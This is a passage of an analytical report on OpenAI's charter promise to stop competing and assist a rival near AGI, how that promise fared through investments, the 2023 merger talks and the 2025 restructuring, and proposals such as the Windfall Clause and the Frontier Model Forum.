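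OpenAI would also have decided for itself whether the promise had been triggered. Its leaders stood to lose their positions and their place in history, and each undefined phrase would have given them a plausible reason to keep delaying. In 2018, no neutral body had the knowledge to make the decision instead. Brockman recommended to Congress that governments invest in measuring AI progress, because teams doing this in different countries would have reason to share findings and develop common standards. An outside panel could have used such measurements to decide when the promise applied, but OpenAI did not propose one.

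A rival might have exaggerated its progress to get OpenAI to stop competing. Labs already had reasons to sound close to a breakthrough, such as attracting staff and investors, and the clause added another. This worry is easier to answer than the others, because OpenAI could have insisted on seeing the evidence before it signed anything, and its researchers would have discovered a bluff once they began working with the rival. A lab that was bluffing would have had to turn down their help, which would have been a reason to doubt its claims. The opposite problem seems harder. A lab that was really close might have hidden it to avoid alarming governments or spurring on competitors, and OpenAI would then never have known that it was time to stop.

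Help could also have brought AGI forward. In the example above, the leader gains two months from OpenAI's staff, and nothing obliges it to spend them on testing. Even if it does, some kinds of preparation, such as passing laws, take time regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed whatever the labs do, so a faster leader has less of both when it finishes. OpenAI could have limited the danger by helping only with safety, but this would have increased the leader's margin by less.

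A merger is also in tension with the charter's promise to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", because the clause would have put two of the strongest groups in the field under one management. That is safer than a race if the management is good. But if OpenAI had misjudged the project's values, it would have strengthened the project while removing a check on it.

### Cooperation without giving up the race

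A year later, Askell and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a much less drastic form of cooperation. Labs could keep competing, provided they developed AI responsibly "with the understanding that others will do likewise". This would not require anyone to determine which lab is ahead, or any lab to cease to exist.

The two approaches also rest on different assumptions about the race. OpenAI's clause concerns "late-stage" development, which makes sense if the race has a finish line. The 2019 paper treats that idea as speculative and says AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. In that case, there may be no clear moment when one project is about to succeed and the others should join it. A common standard of care would still be useful, but labs would have to keep to it indefinitely.

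The researchers proposed common standards that were compatible with the clause, and did not present them as a replacement for it. Labs could have followed the standards for years and kept stop-and-assist for a late-stage emergency. But the standards would require a moderate sacrifice shared by every lab, while the clause would require one lab to give up nearly everything. By the 2019 paper's reasoning about exposure to loss, the standards should have been much easier to sustain.

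### The charter's authority inside OpenAI

OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it published the charter, and The Next Web welcomed this because a nonprofit did not have to please shareholders. But Altman was already looking for investors. Two weeks before the charter, Zilis told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested in investing for a return capped at 50 times their money, and that they seemed willing to do it "just for access reasons". A company that had paid for access to OpenAI's work would have had an obvious reason to object if OpenAI gave that work to a competitor.

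In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the original nonprofit's board, in which investors and staff could earn only a limited return. Every investor and employee signed an agreement, with a large purple box at the top, that the company's duty to advance the charter's aims came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. OpenAI repeated the promise to stop competing in the announcement, and added that a merger with another organisation might mean "reduced or zero payouts to investors".

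The board then had eight members, three of whom (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman) worked for the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A decision to merge with a rival would presumably have been such a case, so directors with a stake could not have voted on it. The rules partly answer the complaint that OpenAI itself would decide whether its promise applied.

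The arrangement removed an obstacle to keeping the promise, since investors who had signed could hardly complain if OpenAI stopped competing. But the agreements, as OpenAI described them, were with its own backers and staff, and gave a rival lab no way to insist that OpenAI stop. If the board decided that no project qualified, nobody outside OpenAI had an obvious way to challenge the decision.

The Next Web (2020), relaying an investigation by Karen Hao for MIT Technology Review, reported that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed its charter, and that Brockman recited the charter "like scripture". Presumably this affected everyday conduct more than the promise to stop competing did, since no individual employee could carry out that promise. Hao also suggested that the lab had become preoccupied with secrecy and protecting its image, which would have made it harder for outsiders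 to tell how it interpreted the promise.

The first investors in OpenAI LP included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the board. Altman told Musk in an email that month that all the investors understood they should never expect a profit. He added that OpenAI was now discussing "a multi-billion dollar investment" and that potential investors in the next round seemed to like the structure.

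## What happened to OpenAI's promise, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have ever used its stop-and-assist clause. The promise still became weaker, starting with Microsoft's large investment, which Altman had mentioned to Musk in March 2019.

### Microsoft's power to block a merger

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the deal in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (New Yorker, 6 April 2026). The article drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei had taken at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. The blogger thezvi quotes its central passage in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was that OpenAI keep the clause some staff called "merge and assist". Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone.

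Amodei recalled, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." According to Amodei, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this.

Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals, and the notes are his own. He and the other leaders had also quarrelled over who should run the lab. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Musk's lawsuit, refers to a memo in which he wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Amodei's conditions seemed unfair to him overall, though he did not know them precisely. None of this has much bearing on whether Microsoft had a veto, since the wording of a contract is easy to check and Altman reportedly replied only that he had forgotten the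 argument.

Even with a veto over mergers in place, OpenAI could have kept part of its promise by stopping its training of large models or lending its safety researchers to another lab. Amodei's 80% therefore makes sense only if the merger was the main point of the clause, as the clause's name among staff suggests. But the more help OpenAI gave, the closer the arrangement would have come to a merger. A lab that wanted OpenAI's models and most of its staff would probably have had to negotiate with Microsoft too.

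Three months earlier, OpenAI had made its investors agree to put the charter ahead of their returns. That agreement would not necessarily have stopped one of them from using a separate right to block a merger. If Farrow and Marantz are right, OpenAI had given a company with its own AI business a say over whether OpenAI could keep its promise.

Amodei, who had pressed hardest for the clause, later left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. He now led a lab that might one day ask OpenAI to honour the clause.

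### The merger talks of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Over the weekend, the four remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic under which Amodei would have led both companies. This seems to be the closest OpenAI has come to joining a rival.

According to the first reports, OpenAI started the talks. Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, in The Information, cited a person with direct knowledge who said the board had raised the merger while trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter who said Amodei had turned down both the job and the merger.

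Sutskever, one of the four directors, gave a different account in a sworn deposition. He did not know whether Helen Toner, another director, had contacted Anthropic or the reverse, but he said Anthropic had proposed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, probably on the Saturday. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited about the idea but saw practical difficulties.

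Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal because he did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief, and he believed they ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were.

In all these accounts, the two sides discussed a merger that weekend and Anthropic did not go ahead. The accounts differ on who proposed it and how much Anthropic wanted it. Sutskever is a good witness to the call he was on, but he knew about the first contact only from others. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly disputed his testimony soon after its release. According to the same article, Sutskever named her as the person who suggested the merger, but in the transcript he says he does not know who made the first approach. The public evidence does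 not settle who proposed the merger.

More testimony followed when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026. On 11 May, Sutskever confirmed that the directors had met Anthropic about the proposal and said he was "not excited" about merging with another company, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner called putting Amodei in charge "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which summarises coverage by The Verge. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* adds that OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign, and that Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had expected to steady the company, was no longer willing to serve as interim chief executive. The AIChief and Vocolife articles are short second-hand summaries, so their details should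 be treated with some caution, but they fit Palazzolo's report that the board was looking for a new leader.

Nobody in these accounts cites the stop-and-assist clause, and the circumstances didn't fit it well. The clause applied to a project that was close to building AGI, and none of the participants is on record as thinking that Anthropic was. The Decoder reported that Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive that Sunday, denied that the board had fired Altman over safety. Still, the merger would have served much of the clause's purpose by removing a leading competitor and putting OpenAI's resources under people who had left it to start a lab more focused on safety. Some directors may have thought of the charter without mentioning it.

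The weekend also exposed a weakness in any plan to merge leading labs, which is that a board cannot force employees to stay after a merger. Hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and others at a new subsidiary. If most of the researchers had gone there, Anthropic would have acquired OpenAI's name and models but not the people who could build the next ones, and the number of competitors would not have fallen.

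Marketing AI Institute guessed that the practical obstacles involved the two companies' agreements with investors. That is plausible, since Microsoft could presumably have blocked the merger if it still had the veto Amodei described. But there is no evidence that Microsoft used a veto or that Anthropic was worried about one.

Altman returned within days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director, lost their board seats. Both women testified at the trial, which ended on 18 May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding commitments and left the clause untested in court.

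### A safety promise that was easier to keep

In mid-2023, a few months before the merger talks, OpenAI also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team. The team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, would work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. According to the article, Leike complained to Murati, who told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its best hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

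This pledge should have been much easier to keep than the stop-and-assist clause. It specified a number and required no forecast about AGI, and the team that was supposed to benefit worked inside the company and could complain. If OpenAI delivered a tenth or less of what it had pledged, it would be unwise to rely on its goodwill alone to keep a vaguer promise that could make it lose its whole business.

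### The charter in the 2025 restructuring

Until October 2025, OpenAI's staff and investors were subject to a company agreement that put the mission and the charter's principles above any duty to make a profit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control of it. The proposal did not mention the charter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, quoted the agreement when it objected to OpenAI's plans to restructure.

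OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both agreed not to object, on conditions that included keeping the charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), will use the charter's principles "to execute the mission". Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company "will publish" the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

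The charter therefore survived the restructuring, including its stop-and-assist clause. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

It is much less clear that anyone could make OpenAI keep the promise. A duty to use a document's principles is harder to enforce than a duty to publish it, especially when one of those principles leaves its terms to "case-by-case agreements". Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the clause.

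| Who | What they could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco | The memorandum does not define what following the charter requires |
| Delaware's attorney general | Act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" | The directors have wide room to judge what serves the mission |
| The nonprofit's board | Appoint and remove the company's directors, and halt a model's release through its safety committee | Most of its members also sit on the company's board |
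| Other shareholders | Remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year, by a two-thirds vote | They would probably use this power to keep OpenAI competing |
| A rival lab | Ask for help | The memorandum gives it no rights |

An attorney general could make a reasonable case for enforcing the promise. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, when they decide "safety and security issues". OpenAI put the stop-and-assist clause under the heading "Long-term safety" in its charter, and said it included the clause because it feared having too little time for precautions. If a decision to keep racing counts as a safety issue, the directors may not reject the clause on the grounds that following it would ruin investors.

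OpenAI could answer that a decision to compete is business strategy. A court might agree, because the safety committee's powers mainly concern how the company develops and releases models. The company could also accept that the decision is a safety issue and argue that competing best serves its mission. That argument would be harder to refute, because a court would have to overrule the directors on a question about the future of AI.

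Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had "re-committed" to the promise, but that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the document that legally establishes the company. The certificate does not include it. The group also asked how OpenAI would put the promise into practice, which the company does not appear to have explained.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI may change the charter. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a move out of the state, but this list does not include changes to the charter. The memorandum refers to the charter "as published" at a particular web address. If that means the text of October 2025, removing the clause would breach an agreement that OpenAI cannot end without the attorney general's consent.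 But it could also mean whatever OpenAI later puts on the page, in which case OpenAI could remove the clause by editing the page.

The restructuring also gave the nonprofit a financial reason to keep the company competing, since most of the nonprofit's wealth depends on the company. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and it will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed. OpenAI's 2019 rule barring directors with a financial stake from certain votes does not address this conflict, because the stake belongs to the nonprofit itself.

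The nonprofit's board had not become much more independent a year later, either. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's compliance with the agreement, found that only two of the board's eleven members did not also sit on the company's board. One of them was Paul Christiano, who had worked on the joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper of 2017. He joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent member.

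### New principles beside the old charter

On 26 April 2026, Altman published a new statement of OpenAI's principles that omitted the promise to stop competing. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new text as more personal, more political and more concerned with the present than the charter. Index.vn called the change on competition a "180-degree shift" and interpreted the new text to mean that OpenAI would, if necessary, put staying competitive ahead of making AI available to everyone.

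Euronews went further and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI may well intend this, but leaving the promise out of a new document does not withdraw it. The full charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 with the clause unchanged, and the company does not appear to have announced that it was withdrawing the promise.

Earlier in April, Altman had used his personal blog to give a reason for the change of emphasis. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution he saw was to share the technology widely so that "no one" has the ring. If sole control of AGI is the greatest danger, the promise to assist a leading project looks like a mistake.

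Altman's argument is serious, but it also suited a company that was raising billions of dollars and preparing for a stock market listing that might value it at $1 trillion. Sutskever, who had left in 2024, testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion. By 2026 a merger that left investors with nothing would have destroyed some of the largest fortunes in the industry, including those of people who had helped found the lab.

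OpenAI now has two sets of principles. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guide its work, and linked to the April statement. Eight months earlier, it had agreed with California that the charter describes the principles it will use. The two documents do not openly conflict, because the April statement leaves out the promise without rejecting it. But an attorney general could reasonably ask which one OpenAI would follow if a rival were close to AGI. Tech Brew reported that insiders told the New Yorker the charter no longer guides how the company behaves.

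### Had the trigger already been met?

In a June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz suggested that if AGI was as close as OpenAI's leaders believed, then by the charter's standard the time had arguably come for OpenAI to stop competing with other companies and work with them.

daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a blog post that makes the argument in more detail. Altman's predictions for AGI had shortened to roughly two years, the period in OpenAI's suggested trigger, and OpenAI's main models were behind Anthropic's and Google's on public leaderboards. The post argued that a rival was therefore likely to reach AGI first within two years, and that OpenAI should give up the race. Its larger point was that economic incentives had overtaken the founders'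 ideals.

The forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance that a particular project will succeed, while a prediction that AGI is two years away may concern the whole field. Suppose three labs are equally likely to succeed, and there is a 50% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. If their chances are independent, each lab has only about a 21% chance. The labs use similar methods, so their chances are not really independent. But even if all three were certain to succeed or fail together, each would have a chance of exactly 50%, and the trigger requires more than that.

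The argument is stronger if Altman was forecasting OpenAI's own progress, because a rival ahead of OpenAI should then have at least as good a chance of reaching AGI. But a leaderboard only measures how released models perform on particular tests. A lab might lead it and still lack something essential for AGI, or trail it while keeping a stronger model in-house. The order at the top can also change with the next release, so OpenAI would need better evidence before giving up its business.

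The rival must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" as well. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since its founders came from OpenAI and most of OpenAI's directors were willing to consider merging with it in 2023. Google is a harder case because OpenAI's founders feared it so much. But the charter left the decision to OpenAI, and its current leaders have shown no sign of thinking either company deserves their help. If both qualified and were about equally close to building AGI, OpenAI would also have to choose between them.

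OpenAI could also reply that it never promised to act automatically, because it offered the trigger only as an example. On that reading, even a forecast that met the condition exactly would only oblige OpenAI to begin talks. That is probably the correct reading of the wording, but it makes the promise almost impossible to break.

So OpenAI had probably not broken the literal terms of the clause, at least on the evidence in the post. The critics have a better case when they appeal to the clause's purpose. OpenAI had made the promise for the last stage of AGI development, and Altman was now saying that the takeoff had begun. A company that took the promise seriously would then have explained which rivals it considered safe and what evidence would persuade it to stop. OpenAI does not seem to have published either explanation.

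Stopping might not have achieved much anyway, because Anthropic and Google were both close to the front and would still have been competing with each other. A sincere board could therefore read the clause in 2026, agree that a rival was near AGI, and still conclude that humanity would be no safer if OpenAI left the race.

This may be why the clause appears to have played little part in the debate since September 2026, when leading figures in the industry called for a slowdown. They asked the labs to limit their pace together, which did not require any company to decide that a rival deserved to win. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and argued that, from a commercial point of view, competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". In 2018 Brockman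 had told Congress that companies should come together under one roof before anyone built such a system.

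## The Windfall Clause and promises to share extreme profits

Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a lab would sign a contract, years in advance, to give away part of its profits if they ever became a significant share of the world economy. Unlike OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, which would have taken one lab out of the race, it would have left every lab competing and reduced what the winner could keep. *Windfall Clause*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the original idea to Nick Bostrom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a schedule of payments backed by a legal argument. OpenAI helped fund the work.

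The main concern behind the Windfall Clause, ahead of racing between labs, was that AI might make many people permanently unemployable while the shareholders of a few companies collected most of the gains. Other researchers later developed the argument that sharing those gains would also make labs more careful.

### How much a lab would owe

O’Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as income above a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, for example 1%. Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profits within its band. World output is now very roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these figures:

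| Yearly pre-tax profits, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of this band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A lab with profits of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. The total, $250.8 billion, is about 10.5% of its profits.

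The 1% band is partly meant to give labs practice in paying. Large American companies already give away about that much, and a lab that had made small payments for years could hardly argue later that it never meant to be bound. In 2018 Apple earned about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only company to reach the second band. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever reached the third.

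"The Windfall Clause" leaves open who would receive the money but outlines three possibilities: a fund run by experts in human welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a body that would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

### Why sharing the prize might slow the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the pledge to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, a leader's enmity towards its rivals, e, tempts it to cut safety. If the winner must give a share τ of the prize to causes that the losers also value, losing hurts less, which has much the same effect as the "low advantage" factor of Askell and colleagues. The effective enmity falls to

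e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

where d measures how little a lab values the donations. At 0 it values them as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it considers them as bad as a disaster.

Take two labs with an enmity of 1 and a lead of only 0.1, the close race in which the leader chose a safety level of 0.1. If d is 0.4, the pledge changes the result as follows:

| Share of the prize given away | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
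|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 90% |
| 10.5%, as in the example above | 0.11 | 89% |
| 50% | 0.16 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 36% |
| 94% | 1 | 0% |

So a payment on the scale proposed in 2020 would barely affect a close race. Bova and colleagues get their encouraging results from much larger pledges, up to the entire prize, and found that labs could still gain by signing. With two labs, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, each lab expects to do better by pledging everything if d is no higher than about 0.4, because avoiding a disaster is worth more to it than the profits. Signing becomes more attractive as labs are added or the race becomes more dangerous in other ways.

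Their version takes effect only if every competitor joins, which protects a lab from being the only one to sign. That condition is reasonable with three labs, but with thirty it comes close to giving any lab that dislikes the idea a veto.

Bova and colleagues also found that labs would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. A lab that is still racing gets a safer race in return for its pledge. But the model assumes that the winner pays, even though it gains nothing more by doing so.

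The blogger Larks argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that a pledge could intensify the race between AI companies. If managers choose the recipients, the clause moves money from a broad group of shareholders to the control of a chief executive, who could spend it on political causes. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that must give away half its profits. The founder's own share of profits falls from 10% to 5%, but the founder now directs another 50%. A rival with different politics would then have more reason to win. Larks suggested naming the recipients in advance. The 2020 sketches partly do this by sending the money to separate bodies, so the criticism applies mainly to loosely written pledges.

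### Cheap while a windfall looked unlikely

A lab that signed the Windfall Clause might attract idealistic researchers, please its customers and give governments less reason to seize its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues thought signing would cost little. They imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, and then owing $488 billion a year. After discounting the future payments by 10% a year and weighting them by the 1% chance, they put the expected cost at $649 million. That was about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

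O'Keefe and colleagues used the same reasoning to answer shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may give away company money if the gift is reasonable and plausibly benefits the company. Courts take guidance from the limit on tax-deductible donations, which was 10% of taxable income. A windfall payment could easily exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the directors by the expected cost on the day they signed. They compared the pledge to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, though the company had been valued at only $100 million earlier that year, but issuing them was a sensible decision at the time.

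A shareholder would also have only about three years from the signing to sue. After that, a court would be reluctant to cancel a contract that innocent recipients had relied on. The report concedes that judges might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

This defence gets weaker as a lab gets closer to a windfall. If a lab today had a 20% chance of earning 2% of world output every year, starting in ten years, the same method would put its expected cost at about $175 billion, roughly 270 times the 2019 figure. Its directors could no longer describe the pledge as ordinary philanthropy. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that time was short, and pointed out that a firm's willingness to sign would be evidence that it did not expect a windfall, since its directors have a duty to shareholders. A lab with a good chance of a windfall would therefore be less likely to sign.

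Investors might also prefer a rival that had not signed the clause. The report's best answer was for labs to pay in shares instead of cash, so they could still offer new investors a prior claim on profits. The report accepted that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably put careful labs at a disadvantage.

### Could anyone collect the money?

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, doubted that the Windfall Clause would still bind a company once its profits became extreme. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a critique written in 2020, he imagined a company with profits of $11 trillion that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion in a single year on lawyers to escape its promise. Its opponents would be relying on a contract drafted years earlier for perhaps $10 million, a millionth as much. The most lopsided case he described was McDonald's libel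 suit against two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 while the company reportedly spent several million dollars, a ratio still below a thousand to one.

Leike exaggerated the temptation, because no company should spend more on escaping a debt than it owes. Under the 2020 schedule, with world output at $120 trillion, the company in his example would owe just under $2 trillion. A forum reader also replied that hiring more lawyers soon stops helping. Both points are fair, but $2 trillion would still pay for a great deal of lobbying as well as litigation. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that a company this rich might bribe or threaten officials. They suggested choosing courts in countries with reliable enforcement, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. The last measure depends on the company giving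 its best system to the people suing it.

A company might avoid paying without defying a court by moving its profits out of the clause's reach. The report addresses the simplest ways to do this. The contract could count the profits of every subsidiary, and a company may not lawfully pay dividends out of money it owes to others. If the company sells its AI to a firm that has not signed, the sale price counts as profit.

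The last answer works less well for an early sale. If a lab sold its most promising technology for $1 trillion before anyone was sure what it was worth, the sale would fall in the 1% band. The lab would owe only $8.8 billion, and the buyer would owe nothing on the trillions it later earned from the technology.

Reinvestment is harder still to deal with. A lab can spend its income on researchers and computing power, report modest profits, and become very powerful without triggering the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw wasteful spending of this kind but also wanted to allow prudent investment, and they left the accounting rules for later. They considered basing payments on a company's stock market value, which managers have less reason to push down, but a company could then owe billions in a year when it made a loss.

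In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, law student John Bridge identifies a different weakness in the clause. Under English law, a court normally compensates the victim of a broken contract for their losses. If a lab broke the agreement before earning a windfall, for instance by selling its technology, a judge might dismiss the lost trillions as "remote speculation" and award very little. The court could instead order the lab to keep its promise, but not if the recipients had given nothing in return, or if the order would make the lab break a contract with an honest buyer. A lab on the verge of a windfall could therefore save money by breaking its promise and paying the damages.

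Will Greenman replied that recipients could easily prove their loss if a lab reported windfall profits and refused to pay, so the danger lies mainly in earlier and subtler breaches. O'Keefe and colleagues had also argued that American courts would often enforce even a one-sided promise to a charity. Bridge recommended that labs promise a unique class of shares, which an English court is more likely to make a company hand over, and let a panel of experts set the damages. He admitted that a lab would try to fill the panel with sceptics about AI.

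### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI's 2019 cap on investors' returns is the closest a leading lab has come to a windfall promise. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

The cap was stricter than the Windfall Clause in that it took everything above the limit, rather than 20% or 50%. It depended on each investor's gain rather than the size of the world economy, so it could apply long before OpenAI earned 1% of world output. But the surplus went to OpenAI's own nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company, so a rival that distrusted OpenAI had little reason to expect a share of the profits.

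The cap may also have been less firm than it looked. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would exceed 600 times in ten years.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring kept the charter but removed the cap, giving investors and staff ordinary shares with no limit on what they could earn. In May of that year, Altman had told employees that the cap made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

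The nonprofit exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for 26% of the company. Suppose that investors and staff could have claimed up to $1 trillion in total under their caps.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

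The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the cap. The nonprofit will get extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold, which would reduce the shortfall.

### From private promises to public ownership

No leading lab appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. When the Future of Humanity Institute published the report, it said it would spend the coming months discussing such ideas with the Partnership on AI and OpenAI. Three years later, Larks knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose.

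By 2026 politicians were proposing to take a share of AI companies rather than rely on voluntary promises. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the American public to own half of the big AI companies (Hale, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*, 2026). His bill would put the money in a national fund that pays dividends and supports housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The fund would hold about $7 trillion in shares.

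In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) saw possible common ground between Sanders and President Trump, whose government already owned part of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI and Dario Amodei have also published ideas for handling AI's economic effects. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic might be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

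In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues considered government stakes in AI companies but expected "intense political opposition". They preferred a voluntary pledge largely because they thought it would be easier to achieve. But they also warned that concentrated wealth and mass unemployment could create immense political pressure to tax or seize AI companies' assets. Many Americans already support a similar measure. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% of respondents supported forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund.

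A compulsory stake would avoid some of the clause's worst problems. No lab would have to volunteer, and a fund that already owned the shares would not need to sue for them after a windfall. Managers could still reinvest profits instead of paying dividends, however. A US law also would not bind labs based abroad, and Sanders's fund would belong to Americans, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to reach people everywhere.

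## Industry bodies and voluntary commitments since 2023

No leading lab signed a Windfall Clause, but from 2023 onwards most of them signed less demanding commitments. Four of them formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and governments obtained written commitments from groups of up to 20 companies. Labs also wrote their own safety policies, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had added terms to theirs that depended on what competitors did.

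### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Google and Microsoft had also helped found the Partnership on AI, which by then had more than a hundred members, many of them campaign groups and universities. The Forum was only for companies that built the most advanced models. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, required members to develop and deploy "frontier models", show a strong commitment to making them safe, and contribute to joint projects.

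The Frontier Model Forum's founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this would have excluded a lab that had only caught up with the leader. The Forum's *Our mission* now defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be almost a year behind and still qualify, and the Forum says it made the definition broad on purpose.

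Few companies have joined the Forum since it was founded. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. The members do not include xAI, Europe's Mistral or any Chinese developer. Weak models are unlikely to be the whole reason, because the definition of a frontier model is loose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria also require companies to have a record of safety work and to acknowledge publicly that frontier models are risky, which may deter some companies or disqualify them. Others may never have applied.

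### What members tell one another

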